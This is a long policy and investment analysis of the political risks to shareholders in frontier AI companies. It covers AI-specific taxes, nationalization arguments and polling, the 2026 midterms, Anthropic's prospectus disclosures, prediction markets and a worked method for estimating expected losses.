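Owners bear the whole of a tax on a true windfall. If a company already charges the price that earns it the most, taking half of the excess profit does not change which price that is, so the company has no reason to raise it. Economists tend to like such taxes for that reason, which makes their praise a warning sign for shareholders. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, contrasts a windfall tax, which would not discourage people from using AI, with a token tax, whose cost can spread across the economy because so many businesses use AI to make other things. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (October 2026), by Patel and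 Aparna Mathur, reviews the proposals.

This holds only for unexpected profit. If investors expect a windfall tax before they build a data centre, they will build less unless the normal return set in the law is as high as the return they need. The same Tax Policy Center article points out that a tax on training compute would discourage the training that improves models, and that its base would shrink as training became more efficient. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, opposes such a tax outright.

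For a tax on sales, the split depends on how easily each side can walk away. In a competitive market the rule is:

buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose AI companies can hardly change their capacity within a year, so supply elasticity is 0.5, and demand elasticity is 1.5. Buyers then bear a quarter of the tax and sellers three quarters. At an 11 percent margin, a 5 percent sales tax would take about a third of the sellers' profit. If supply elasticity later rises to 4.5, buyers bear three quarters of the tax, and it takes about a ninth of the profit.

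AI companies have unusually good reason to worry about the early years of a new tax. Anthropic has committed to buy about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to thezvi's report on its draft prospectus, and most of the deals are noncancelable. It must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether it uses the capacity or not. Such a company would rather sell its tokens at a lower net price than leave the chips idle, so it would absorb most of the tax. It could order less capacity only when its contracts ran out, and Google, Amazon and Nvidia would then bear some of the cost too.

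Competition from abroad would also keep prices down. The AI Daily Brief argues that a tax on American providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) answers part of this objection by defining the token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale, which a foreign company selling to an American customer would also owe. But an American business that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines buys no tokens, so the tax would not apply.

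Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would exempt much of what AI companies sell. The two economists distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital, and they would tax only the services. When a law firm uses a model to draft contracts, a tax on the tokens raises the cost of its work, and its clients may then pay sales tax on top. Taxing machines that help to build other machines also slows growth. If consumers provided a fifth of the invented company's revenue, a 5 percent tax limited to final use would cost it at most $600 million a year instead of $3 billion. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The article notes that Anthropic had no input.)

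Their longer working paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), is less reassuring for people who plan to hold AI shares for decades. They describe a first stage in which AI replaces much human labour, so governments can no longer depend on taxing wages and have to rely more on taxing consumption. In a later stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources. Human consumption then becomes a smaller part of the economy, and taxing the resources that AI systems accumulate may become desirable. On this account, the heavy taxes on capital come in the second stage, when long-term holders expect most of their returns.

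Taxes on shareholders affect charities differently from taxes on companies. In June, Amodei suggested that governments might need to fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law. American charities generally pay no capital gains tax, and private foundations pay only 1.39 percent on their investment income, so a higher capital gains rate would cost them little when they sold shares. They might still lose something if taxable investors paid less for the shares. A tax on the company reduces the profit behind every share, including those held by tax-exempt charities.

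### Why a tax expected later lowers the price today

A share price is what investors will pay now for the after-tax profit they expect later. For AI companies, nearly all of that profit is still to come. According to a June 2026 commentary in Fortune, the rise in AI companies' share prices does not yet reflect taxable profits.

The invented company is worth $1 trillion and earns $30 billion a year. That price makes sense if, for example, it pays out all its profit, the profit grows by 5 percent a year forever, and investors want a return of 8 percent. On those assumptions, the share of today's value that comes from profit after year *n* is (1.05 ÷ 1.08)ⁿ. That share is 87 percent for profit after year five and 75 percent for profit after year ten.

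If investors become certain that the government will start taking 35 percent of profits in five years, the shares lose about 30 percent that day, which is 35 percent of the 87 percent of their value that comes from profits after year five. If the tax starts in ten years, they still lose about 26 percent. If investors see only a one in five chance of the five-year version, the price drops by about 6 percent, and the fund's $10 million becomes $9.4 million before anyone has introduced a bill.

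Someone who buys after the price falls pays less and can still expect 8 percent a year. The loss therefore stays with whoever held the shares when opinion changed, even if they sell afterwards.

Harbour Energy, the largest producer in the North Sea, earned about $2.5 billion before tax in 2022 and $8 million after tax. The main reason for the difference was a charge of about $1.5 billion for what Britain's levy would cost in later years, which accounting rules required the company to record at once.

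Uncertainty can also raise the return investors demand. In July, Bridgewater's chief investment officers warned clients that government action on AI could reduce the return on capital or make long-term investments harder to judge, according to CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn*. If the invented company's investors wanted 9 percent instead of 8 and nothing else changed, its value would fall from $1 trillion to $750 billion. A few months of vague talk about taxes would hardly raise the required return by a full point, but even a tenth of a point would lower the value by about 3 percent.

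The main taxes would affect the invented company roughly as follows, if each is permanent and starts immediately. The figures don't include the effect of customers leaving when prices rise.

| Tax | Yearly cost to the company | Retained fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent windfall tax at today's profit of $30 billion | Nothing | 1 |
| Virginia's electricity rate on five gigawatts | $0.5 billion | 0.98 |
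| 5 percent of sales, half passed on to customers | $1.5 billion | 0.95 |
| 5 percent of sales, none passed on | $3 billion | 0.9 |
| 35 percent of sales, half passed on | $10.5 billion | 0.65 |
| 50 percent windfall tax once profit reaches $100 billion | $35 billion | 0.65 |

The fund can use 0.9 for this route in the ordinary case and 0.65 in the bad case. For a company with Anthropic's present margin, the ordinary figure should be lower, perhaps 0.8, because a 5 percent tax on sales would take 45 percent of this year's profit. But margins should widen as the company grows, so the tax would take a smaller part of the later profits that make up most of the share's value.

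## Whether private ownership of decisive AI can last politically

Some people think that current law and the current Congress hardly matter in the long run, because no country will leave the most powerful AI in private hands for good. A fund that plans to hold AI shares for ten or twenty years should take this argument seriously, even though Congress is unlikely to nationalize anything soon. It has four premises:

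- AI will be a decisive weapon, and states do not leave decisive weapons in private hands.
- AI will destroy so many jobs that voters will not let a few companies' owners keep the gains.
- The companies built their models from knowledge that everyone helped to create.
- The companies themselves warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, so they can hardly object when a government takes charge.

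Few people rely on all four, and some of those quoted most often in support of the argument have made weaker claims than the argument requires.

### Decisive weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the journalist Spencer Ackerman both start from the premise that AI is a weapon. Aschenbrenner, who is mainly worried about China, predicts a government-led project by 2027 or 2028 and expects the companies to end up as something like defence contractors. Ackerman is mainly worried about the companies' owners. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with and, unlike Aschenbrenner, concludes that the state should own the companies.

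People also cite Sam Altman, who said in March 2026, during Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over Claude, that it had long seemed to him that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence. But Futurism reports that he added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Casey Newton, a technology journalist, took him to be against nationalization, at least for now. The public stake Altman favours is only a few percent, which would leave OpenAI in private hands.

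The premise combines a forecast about AI with a claim about what states do, and only the second can be checked against history. Atomic energy supports that claim, since Congress gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in 1946. But private companies with ordinary shareholders build the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry American nuclear warheads, while the government insists on possessing the weapons and deciding when to use them. This history supports a narrower premise, that states do not leave the *use* of decisive weapons in private hands.

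How much the narrower premise threatens shareholders depends on how far an AI company can separate making a model from using it. Lockheed Martin hands over a finished missile and has no further say in where it goes. An AI company normally keeps its model in data centres it controls, and its terms limit what customers may do with it. The Pentagon objected to such limits on Claude. The government could ask for its own copy of the weights and run it on its own machines. It would then decide on military use, and the company would keep its other customers. This would not be enough if officials thought the company's staff or other customers could do as much damage with the model as an army could.

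### Job losses

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to the military. He said in March that if Silicon Valley takes everyone's white-collar jobs and refuses to work with the military, its technology will be nationalized. Elon Musk replied "Good point", according to Futurism. In June Karp said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", and complained that too many of his peers thought nationalization could never happen in America, according to Fortune.

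Karp is warning companies about how they behave, and his warning applies only if both of his conditions hold. Anthropic met the second condition when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Karp's advice also suits Palantir, whose business depends on AI companies being willing to serve the military. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can't then complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

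Mass job loss is the easiest of the premises to check, and so far more people fear it than have experienced it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults found that 72 percent agreed AI will reduce job opportunities. But when Verasight asked the same people how AI companies had affected their own finances, 63 percent said not at all, 25 percent for the worse and 12 percent for the better. A long-term shareholder should watch whether the 25 percent grows.

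Even mass job losses would not automatically lead to state ownership, because a government can tax the companies and pay people who lose their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood's tax proposals assume that much work will disappear, yet leave the companies in private hands. Mass job losses are therefore a stronger reason to expect shareholders to lose money than to expect nationalization.

### Common knowledge

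In his New York Times op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asks who will own and control the future that AI brings. He says the technology is "built on our collective intelligence", meaning the books, code, research and conversations that companies used as training data. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that because the models would be worthless without this data, the public is entitled to share the rewards as co-owners.

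Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* answers that "influence does not create ownership" and that using something does not create a debt. Every company builds on earlier inventions, and the article compares Sanders's claim with President Obama's 2012 remark that business owners "didn't build that" because the public had paid for the roads.

Both sides accept that companies trained their models on vast amounts of other people's work. They disagree about what follows from that, and evidence can't settle the question, though some arguments are better than others. Models would also be worthless without chips and electricity, but Nvidia and the power companies are paid for those and get no automatic right to shares. Sanders's best reply is that Nvidia was paid and most writers were not. That is a good argument for paying writers, whose claims differ greatly in size, but a weaker one for giving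 the federal government half the votes. The same argument would also apply to companies that train small models on the same text, and his bill would leave those companies alone.

For a shareholder, the moral merits of the claim matter less than whether voters find it convincing. The claim may last longer than the other premises because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong. Even if AI makes everyone richer and nobody loses a job, Sanders could still say that the public supplied the material.

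### The companies' own warnings

Ackerman uses the companies' statements against them. He cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block the release of a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He reads those thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm. That is a hostile reading, since most safety laws set a threshold somewhere. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

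Warnings like these lead to political demands. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that his colleagues believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Democrats loudly demanded new regulation that same week, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Adam Thierer notes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for nationalization rose after ChatGPT appeared and again this spring, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful to release at once.

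Most of those demands are for regulation, with good reason. Someone who fears that a model will kill people wants a regulator who can stop its release, and taking half of the company's shares is a poor way to get one. A state that owned half of OpenAI would also have a claim to half of the profit from each new model, which would give it a reason to approve the release. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises Sanders's goals of democratic control and a public share of the gains but rejects the 50 percent stake as the way to reach them.

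Ackerman adds that many people suspect the warnings are meant to make AI sound powerful before a stock market listing. If voters came to believe that, the companies would lose credibility, but the case for taking control of them on safety grounds would also weaken.

### What opponents reply

Thierer mainly objects that direct control of AI would give the state too much power. He groups "soft" versions such as equity stakes with full ownership because both replace competition with political decisions about which firms and uses deserve support. He also thinks government control threatens free speech. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to every industry. David Sacks also opposes nationalization and government stakes.

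The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence for this objection. If the state had owned Anthropic, nobody could have refused the military's demands. But an argument that nationalization would be bad doesn't refute the prediction that private ownership can't last. Governments do unwise things, so the objection protects shareholders only if enough voters share it.

The more useful reply for forecasting is that officials can usually get what they want from a company without owning it, by contract, licence or threat. The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), lists the tools the administration already has, including rules on what AI federal agencies may buy and a voluntary framework with the leading developers, and notes that none of them needed a new law. Taking the companies would also be expensive, because the government would have to compensate the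 owners, replace the researchers who left and pay for new data centres itself. An administration would have to be very frightened, or want the profits very badly, to accept those costs.

Competition also weakens the case for a single public owner. Reason compares today's arguments with those about Facebook in the 2010s, when Senator Warren wanted to treat large platforms as utilities. About seven in ten American teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15, but fewer than a third did by 2022. In late 2025, regulators lost a court case accusing its parent company of monopolizing personal social networking. According to Reason, Facebook might have stayed dominant for good if it had been regulated as a utility.

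Several companies now build models of similar ability, and anyone can download somewhat weaker ones. A state that seized one developer would gain a lead that might last a few months. If it seized all of them, the downloaded models would still be in circulation.

This reply could fail if AI speeds up its own development. METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimates that the pace of improvement at Anthropic doubled in the past year, largely because AI is speeding up the company's internal work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). The race stays close if every leading company speeds up together, but if one pulls away, it might develop something no rival could match, and the comparison with Facebook would no longer apply.

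### Arms and oil

Market economies have long left many strategic industries in private hands. The United States fought the Cold War with weapons from listed companies. It never nationalized its oil industry, although its military depends on fuel. SpaceX, which launches military satellites, was able to list on the stock market in June.

Other countries have been less consistent. The British government bought a controlling stake in the company that became BP in 1914, to secure oil for the navy, and had sold nearly all of it by the end of 1987. Britain also nationalized its main aircraft makers in 1977 and began selling them four years later. Mexico seized its foreign-owned oil companies in 1938, Iran followed in 1951, and state companies now own most of the world's oil reserves.

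The oil seizures mostly hit foreign owners, who had no votes in the country that took their property. The shareholders of American AI companies include millions of American voters, through pension funds and index funds, which gives them some protection. An American fund that holds shares in a foreign developer has much less of this protection.

Oil also shows that governments often care more about revenue than ownership. Britain taxed North Sea producers heavily but left them private, and shareholders in an AI company could face the same treatment.

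### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want more government control of AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans. In Verasight's June survey, 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system.

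Opinion on ownership depends much more on the wording:

| What the pollster asked about | When | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government taking a significant ownership stake in a private company (Napolitan News Service) | August 2025 | 23% | 56% |
| Government having a stake in national security firms that get taxpayer money (The Washington Times) | August 2025 | 62% | Not given |
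| A senator's bill to move half of AI companies' stock to a public fund (Verasight) | June 2026 | 69% | 32% |
| The same bill, with Sanders named (Verasight) | June 2026 | 64% | 36% |

Napolitan News Service, in *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), and The Washington Times (2025) both published the August figures within a week of the Intel deal. Even in the Napolitan survey, more people supported the Intel stake than opposed it.

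Verasight asked about a law requiring AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The question mentions a popular beneficiary but omits the government's voting rights and the cost to pension funds that own the shares. It also had no "not sure" option. When Verasight offered that option in a question about who should settle safety disputes, 35 percent chose it, 49 percent chose the government and 15 percent chose the companies. Only 21 to 24 percent strongly supported the transfer. Naming Sanders seems to lower support for the bill by five points, but with about 850 people in each half of the sample, that gap could easily be due to chance.

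The age pattern should worry long-term holders more. Among people under 30, 81 percent supported the version without Sanders's name, compared with 62 percent of those over 65. The sample in each age group was small, and people may change their minds as they acquire savings, but a fund that holds its shares for twenty years will still own them when today's young voters are middle-aged.

Taxes are popular too. Earlier in June, Verasight showed another 1,000 adults seven policies and let them tick any they would ask for. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 39.9 percent ticked a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone, more than any other policy. Only 8.7 percent wanted officials to do nothing. Public ownership was not one of the seven options.

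The public partly shares Thierer's worry about state power. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that voters now fear Big Tech more than big government, though Republicans and independents are split. Yet most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. People who distrust both Big Tech and the government may prefer rules and taxes to a company run by officials.

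### The 2026 midterm elections

The November 2026 elections left Democrats with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Its effect on votes is harder to judge. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote in a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let them name any issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. Yet in a poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results can all be right,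 because respondents in the last poll were asked specifically about AI, and even more of them cited corruption and the cost of living.

Democratic campaigns spent more advertising money on technology and AI than on all but five other topics, ranking it just behind foreign policy. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, though the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only require approvals or change zoning rules.

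Election spending by groups on either side of the AI debate is weak evidence of whether private ownership can last. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund and which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival, Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many of them were in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

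WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, starting with hearings and subpoenas. It also expects bills on model safety, "kill switches", children's chatbots, job displacement and chip exports. None of the measures it lists would transfer shares to the state. The most ambitious idea in National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is a federal charter for AI companies, like the one banks need. The article also reports that leading Democrats on the tax committees want to tax AI and data centres and end the immediate deduction of equipment costs.

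Forecasters disagree about how much of this will become law before 2029. Hashim expects a bill requiring tests and official approval of the most powerful models to pass within months. He thinks Republicans will feel freer to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign something he would have refused a year ago. Jones Walker thinks Congress is unlikely to change AI policy without the president, since Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two thirds needed to override a veto. The vote counts support Jones Walker's view, and much of Hashim's case depends on how Trump reacts to losing. WilmerHale adds that one serious AI-enabled cyberattack could lead to much more sweeping laws.

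The midterms are therefore good evidence that Americans want to control AI companies, but weak evidence that they want to own them. A better test may come in 2028, when voters choose a president who could sign a bill like Sanders's.

### Control, ownership and loss

People who say that private AI can't last often treat three claims as one: that the government will control AI, that it will own the companies, and that shareholders will lose their money. The evidence for each is different.

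Government control is the most likely outcome, and to some extent it has already happened. The weapons premise and the companies' own warnings are both arguments for it, most voters want it, and officials can impose much of it without Congress. Control can cost shareholders little, as a priority order does, or a lot, as a lasting ban on foreign customers would.

Public ownership is harder to achieve than taxes or regulation. Its supporters would have to persuade Congress that those aren't enough, and the government would then have to pay for the shares or convince the Supreme Court that it needn't. Of the four premises, only the common-knowledge premise leads directly to public ownership, and it is the hardest to settle with evidence. A state can also own shares without using them to control the company. For example, the government must usually vote its Intel shares as the board recommends.

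Shareholders can lose money even when the state neither owns nor directs the company. Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell sharply after the midterms because investors feared that Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Suppose a moratorium kept the invented company's profit at $30 billion for an extra year before growth of 5 percent a year began. At an 8 percent return, the company would be worth about $954 billion instead of $1 trillion, and the fund would lose about $460,000. A company that investors expect to grow faster would lose more of its value.

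State ownership can also help the other shareholders. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) suggests that a public stake could support a company's valuation by making the company harder to attack or tax punitively. Fortune described a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout. It would be one if the government paid for new shares, because the company would get cash it might struggle to raise elsewhere. But Sanders wants the government to get its stake without paying. "We're not buying it," he said when he launched his bill, according to Fortune (2026).

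## How to estimate the likelihood and the expected loss

An export ban, a special tax and a seizure with compensation would cost shareholders very different amounts, and nobody knows which will happen. A fund that wants one figure for the risk has to weight the cost of each measure by its probability. It has to do this separately for different scenarios of AI progress, because the probability of each measure depends on how powerful AI becomes.

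The estimate takes five steps:

1. List a few futures for AI that exclude one another, and give each a probability.
2. For each future, estimate what the company would be worth if the state left it alone. Use today's money, so that a profit in 2040 counts for less than a profit in 2027.
3. For each future, list what the state might do, and give each possibility a probability.
4. Give each possibility a retained fraction, and work out the average fraction for that future.
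5. Combine the futures with this formula:

share of expected value retained = sum of (probability × value × average retained fraction) ÷ sum of (probability × value)

The denominator is what the fund could expect to own if the state did nothing, and the numerator is what it can expect to own given what the state might do.

If several measures could hit the same company, the combination should count as one possibility with one fraction. For example, a free 5 percent stake and a tax that takes a tenth of profit together leave shareholders with 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, of the value. Most of the guesswork is in the third step, where the evidence is a few thinly traded markets, some expert predictions and the likely vote counts in Congress.

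### Forecasts and prediction markets

In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed a 75 percent chance of soft nationalization for at least one frontier AI company and a 40 percent chance of hard nationalization. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, but only two people had answered this question. A month earlier, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* had shown 78 and 47 percent. Manifold uses play money, and few people had bet on this question.

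The two sites agree much less about single companies, which is what a shareholder needs to know. For OpenAI, Metaculus had a 25 percent chance of soft nationalization and a 12 percent chance of hard nationalization, while Manifold had 49 and 21 percent. The Metaculus figures also seem inconsistent with each other. Its 75 percent chance that at least one company would be softly nationalized is what the figures for single companies would imply if the state's treatment of each company were independent. But a government that took control of OpenAI would probably do something similar to Anthropic in the same year, so either the 75 percent is too high or the figures for single companies are too low.

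How useful a forecast is to an investor depends on its wording. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 23 percent. "Control" there means direct managerial authority that is dominant but not necessarily complete, so the question could resolve as yes even if shareholders kept all their shares. Another Manifold question, at 31 percent in February 2025, was whether OpenAI would be nationalized or have the Defense Production Act (DPA) applied to it by mid-2030. One priority order at the usual price might be enough for a yes, and it would cost shareholders almost nothing. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* counts any deal like Intel's that gives the government more than 5 percent of the equity.

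Deadlines matter as much. A 23 percent chance between April 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 7 percent a year. If that yearly chance stayed the same, a fund that held its shares for ten years would face roughly even odds. It probably won't stay the same, since it should rise sharply if AI suddenly advances. Manifold's users also seemed to give little thought to dates. In February 2025 they gave 42 percent to the nationalization of a top US lab by 2030, and only three points more to the nationalization of any frontier lab by the United States or Britain by 2035, although the second question allowed five more years and included a second government.

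Real money doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in early September, bettors on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, put the chance of an Anthropic listing by October 31 at 88.5 percent. The shares began trading on November 19. A well-calibrated market would be wrong about one time in nine at those odds, so this miss proves little. But the date was only eight weeks away, and bankers and lawyers were already working on the listing. Play-money markets are unlikely to do better on events four years away.

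These figures are reason enough to treat state control of a leading company before 2030 as a serious possibility, but they are too rough to settle finer questions, such as whether the probability of hard nationalization is closer to 10 percent or 20 percent.

### Expert predictions and the next Congress

Experts have mostly predicted what the state would do in a particular future, so their views belong in the third step, not the first. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government-led project depends on his dates for superintelligence, but someone who doubts the dates can still accept his account of how officials would respond. In the Cairo Review's account, total state control also depends on how officials perceive the risk and on leaps in AI development. Kalash's view that most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies fits an ordinary future better than a decisive one.

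For the Congress that sits from January 2027, seat counts are more useful than predictions. To override a veto by President Trump with every member voting, Democrats would need 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. A tax bill can avoid a filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some fiscal measures by simple majority, but the president can veto that too. Until January 2029, shareholders therefore mainly have to worry about laws that Trump would sign, such as rules on testing models. Even a 1 percent probability of a compulsory transfer of half the shares seems too high for those two years.

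For the period after that, it helps to split the probability into parts. Suppose AI has put millions of people out of work. There might be an 80 percent chance that a sympathetic president and Congress hold office together at some point, a 40 percent chance that they then take half the shares, and a 50 percent chance that the courts let them do it without compensation. The product is 16 percent. If AI stays ordinary, the first two figures might be 50 and 5 percent, which makes the product about 1 percent. These inputs are all guesses, but each is easier to argue about than the final probability, and a holder can revise one after an election or a court ruling without redoing the others.

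### What Anthropic told investors

US companies must describe the main risks to their business when they list. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's risks took up 38 pages.

Anthropic earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That is under $350 million of the $35 billion it took in over the twelve months to September. The Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026), but even a permanent federal boycott would cost shareholders less than 1 percent of the business if nobody else reacted. Others did react, and in court the company put its possible losses for 2026 at several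 billion dollars, many times what it earns from agencies. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the Pentagon dispute could bring "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. An estimate for Anthropic should therefore put little weight on lost government sales and much more on private customers scared off by the dispute.

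Anthropic warned that the government could repeat the June export restriction. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that the company's IPO filing also mentions the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic told investors that its views on AI could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). That might mean investigations, selectively applied rules, or worse treatment over contracts and staff visas. The company expects to keep voicing its views and backing political groups. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic shareholders should probably assume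 a higher chance of hostile orders than OpenAI shareholders under the present administration, and perhaps a lower chance under the next.

Other risks in the filing would affect the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists AI-specific taxes among them. Anthropic also warned that a serious safety incident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One company's good behaviour therefore gives its owners limited protection against these risks.

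None of these warnings comes with a probability. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. Disclosing a risk makes it much harder for shareholders who lose money to sue over it, so a risk's presence in the list is weak evidence that it is likely. Details such as the share of revenue that comes from the government are more useful, because the company could get into trouble for misstating them.

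Nolan includes a possible nationalization among the filing's political risks. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the filing may omit a cheaper route. The government could take only the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T shares, which together control the company and carry no claim on profit. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, and the state pays $200 million to take them all or $102 million for a controlling 51 percent. If votes and profits are in separate shares, control could cost much less. Porcaro expects the compensation to be more than zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but perhaps far below the company's value.

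Outside shareholders would get none of that money, but they would keep their claims on profit. Porcaro thinks their case for compensation would be surprisingly weak, since Anthropic has told them that its directors may put the company's public purpose ahead of shareholder returns. Their loss would depend on how officials ran the company. If profit fell by a fifth, the retained fraction would be 0.8. No government has tried this, and Porcaro admits that a court might be sceptical and that engineers might leave.

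### Why a share price is not a probability

Now that Anthropic is listed, its share price should reflect the threat of state action, but only as the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Even if an analyst knew that the threat had lowered the price by 6 percent, that could mean a 6 percent chance of losing everything, a 12 percent chance of losing half or a 60 percent chance of losing a tenth.

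In practice the analyst doesn't know the 6 percent either, because there is no identical company free of political risk to compare Anthropic with. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4 percent on November 5, according to The Paypers. The Nasdaq drop came two days after the midterms, and nobody can say how much of it was due to fear of the new Congress. Ordinary business news can also outweigh political news. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* estimates from prediction markets that the company's third-quarter revenue figure cut its value by about 4 percent. Political news would have to raise investors' estimate of the chance of losing half their shares by eight percentage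 points to cause the same fall.

Some buyers also don't weigh the risk of state action, because they buy whatever their index's rules require. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that by the end of the year index funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares Anthropic offered. The offering was less than a tenth of the company, so a small group of buyers sets the price of the rest.

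Analysts usually avoid these problems by studying how a share price changes on the day of the news. They subtract the change that the whole market's movement would explain and treat the remainder as the effect of the announcement. This method hardly works for the June 2026 proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so an analyst would have to use Nvidia or another listed company that Sanders's bill covers. The stake talks, the export restriction and the bill also all came within two weeks, which makes their effects hard to separate. And a fall on the day would measure only how much investors' views had changed, not how worried they already were.

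Prices also can't reflect some outcomes. thezvi notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically, so comparing their prices can't show how likely investors think extinction is.

### The main result

The table shows the third and fourth steps for the invented company, over the time the fund expects to hold its shares. "Decisive AI" means AI that transforms the economy or the balance of military power. The chances are made up, but the retained fractions follow from the terms of each measure.

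| What the state mainly does | Chance if AI stays ordinary | Retained fraction | Chance if AI proves decisive | Retained fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or takes a free 5 percent stake | 70% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Limits who may buy the best models | 7% | 0.85 | 25% | 0.7 |
| Adds a special tax | 20% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Takes half of the shares by law | 1% | 0.4 | 15% | 0.4 |
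| Seizes the company and pays compensation | 1% | 0.78 | 15% | 0.29 |
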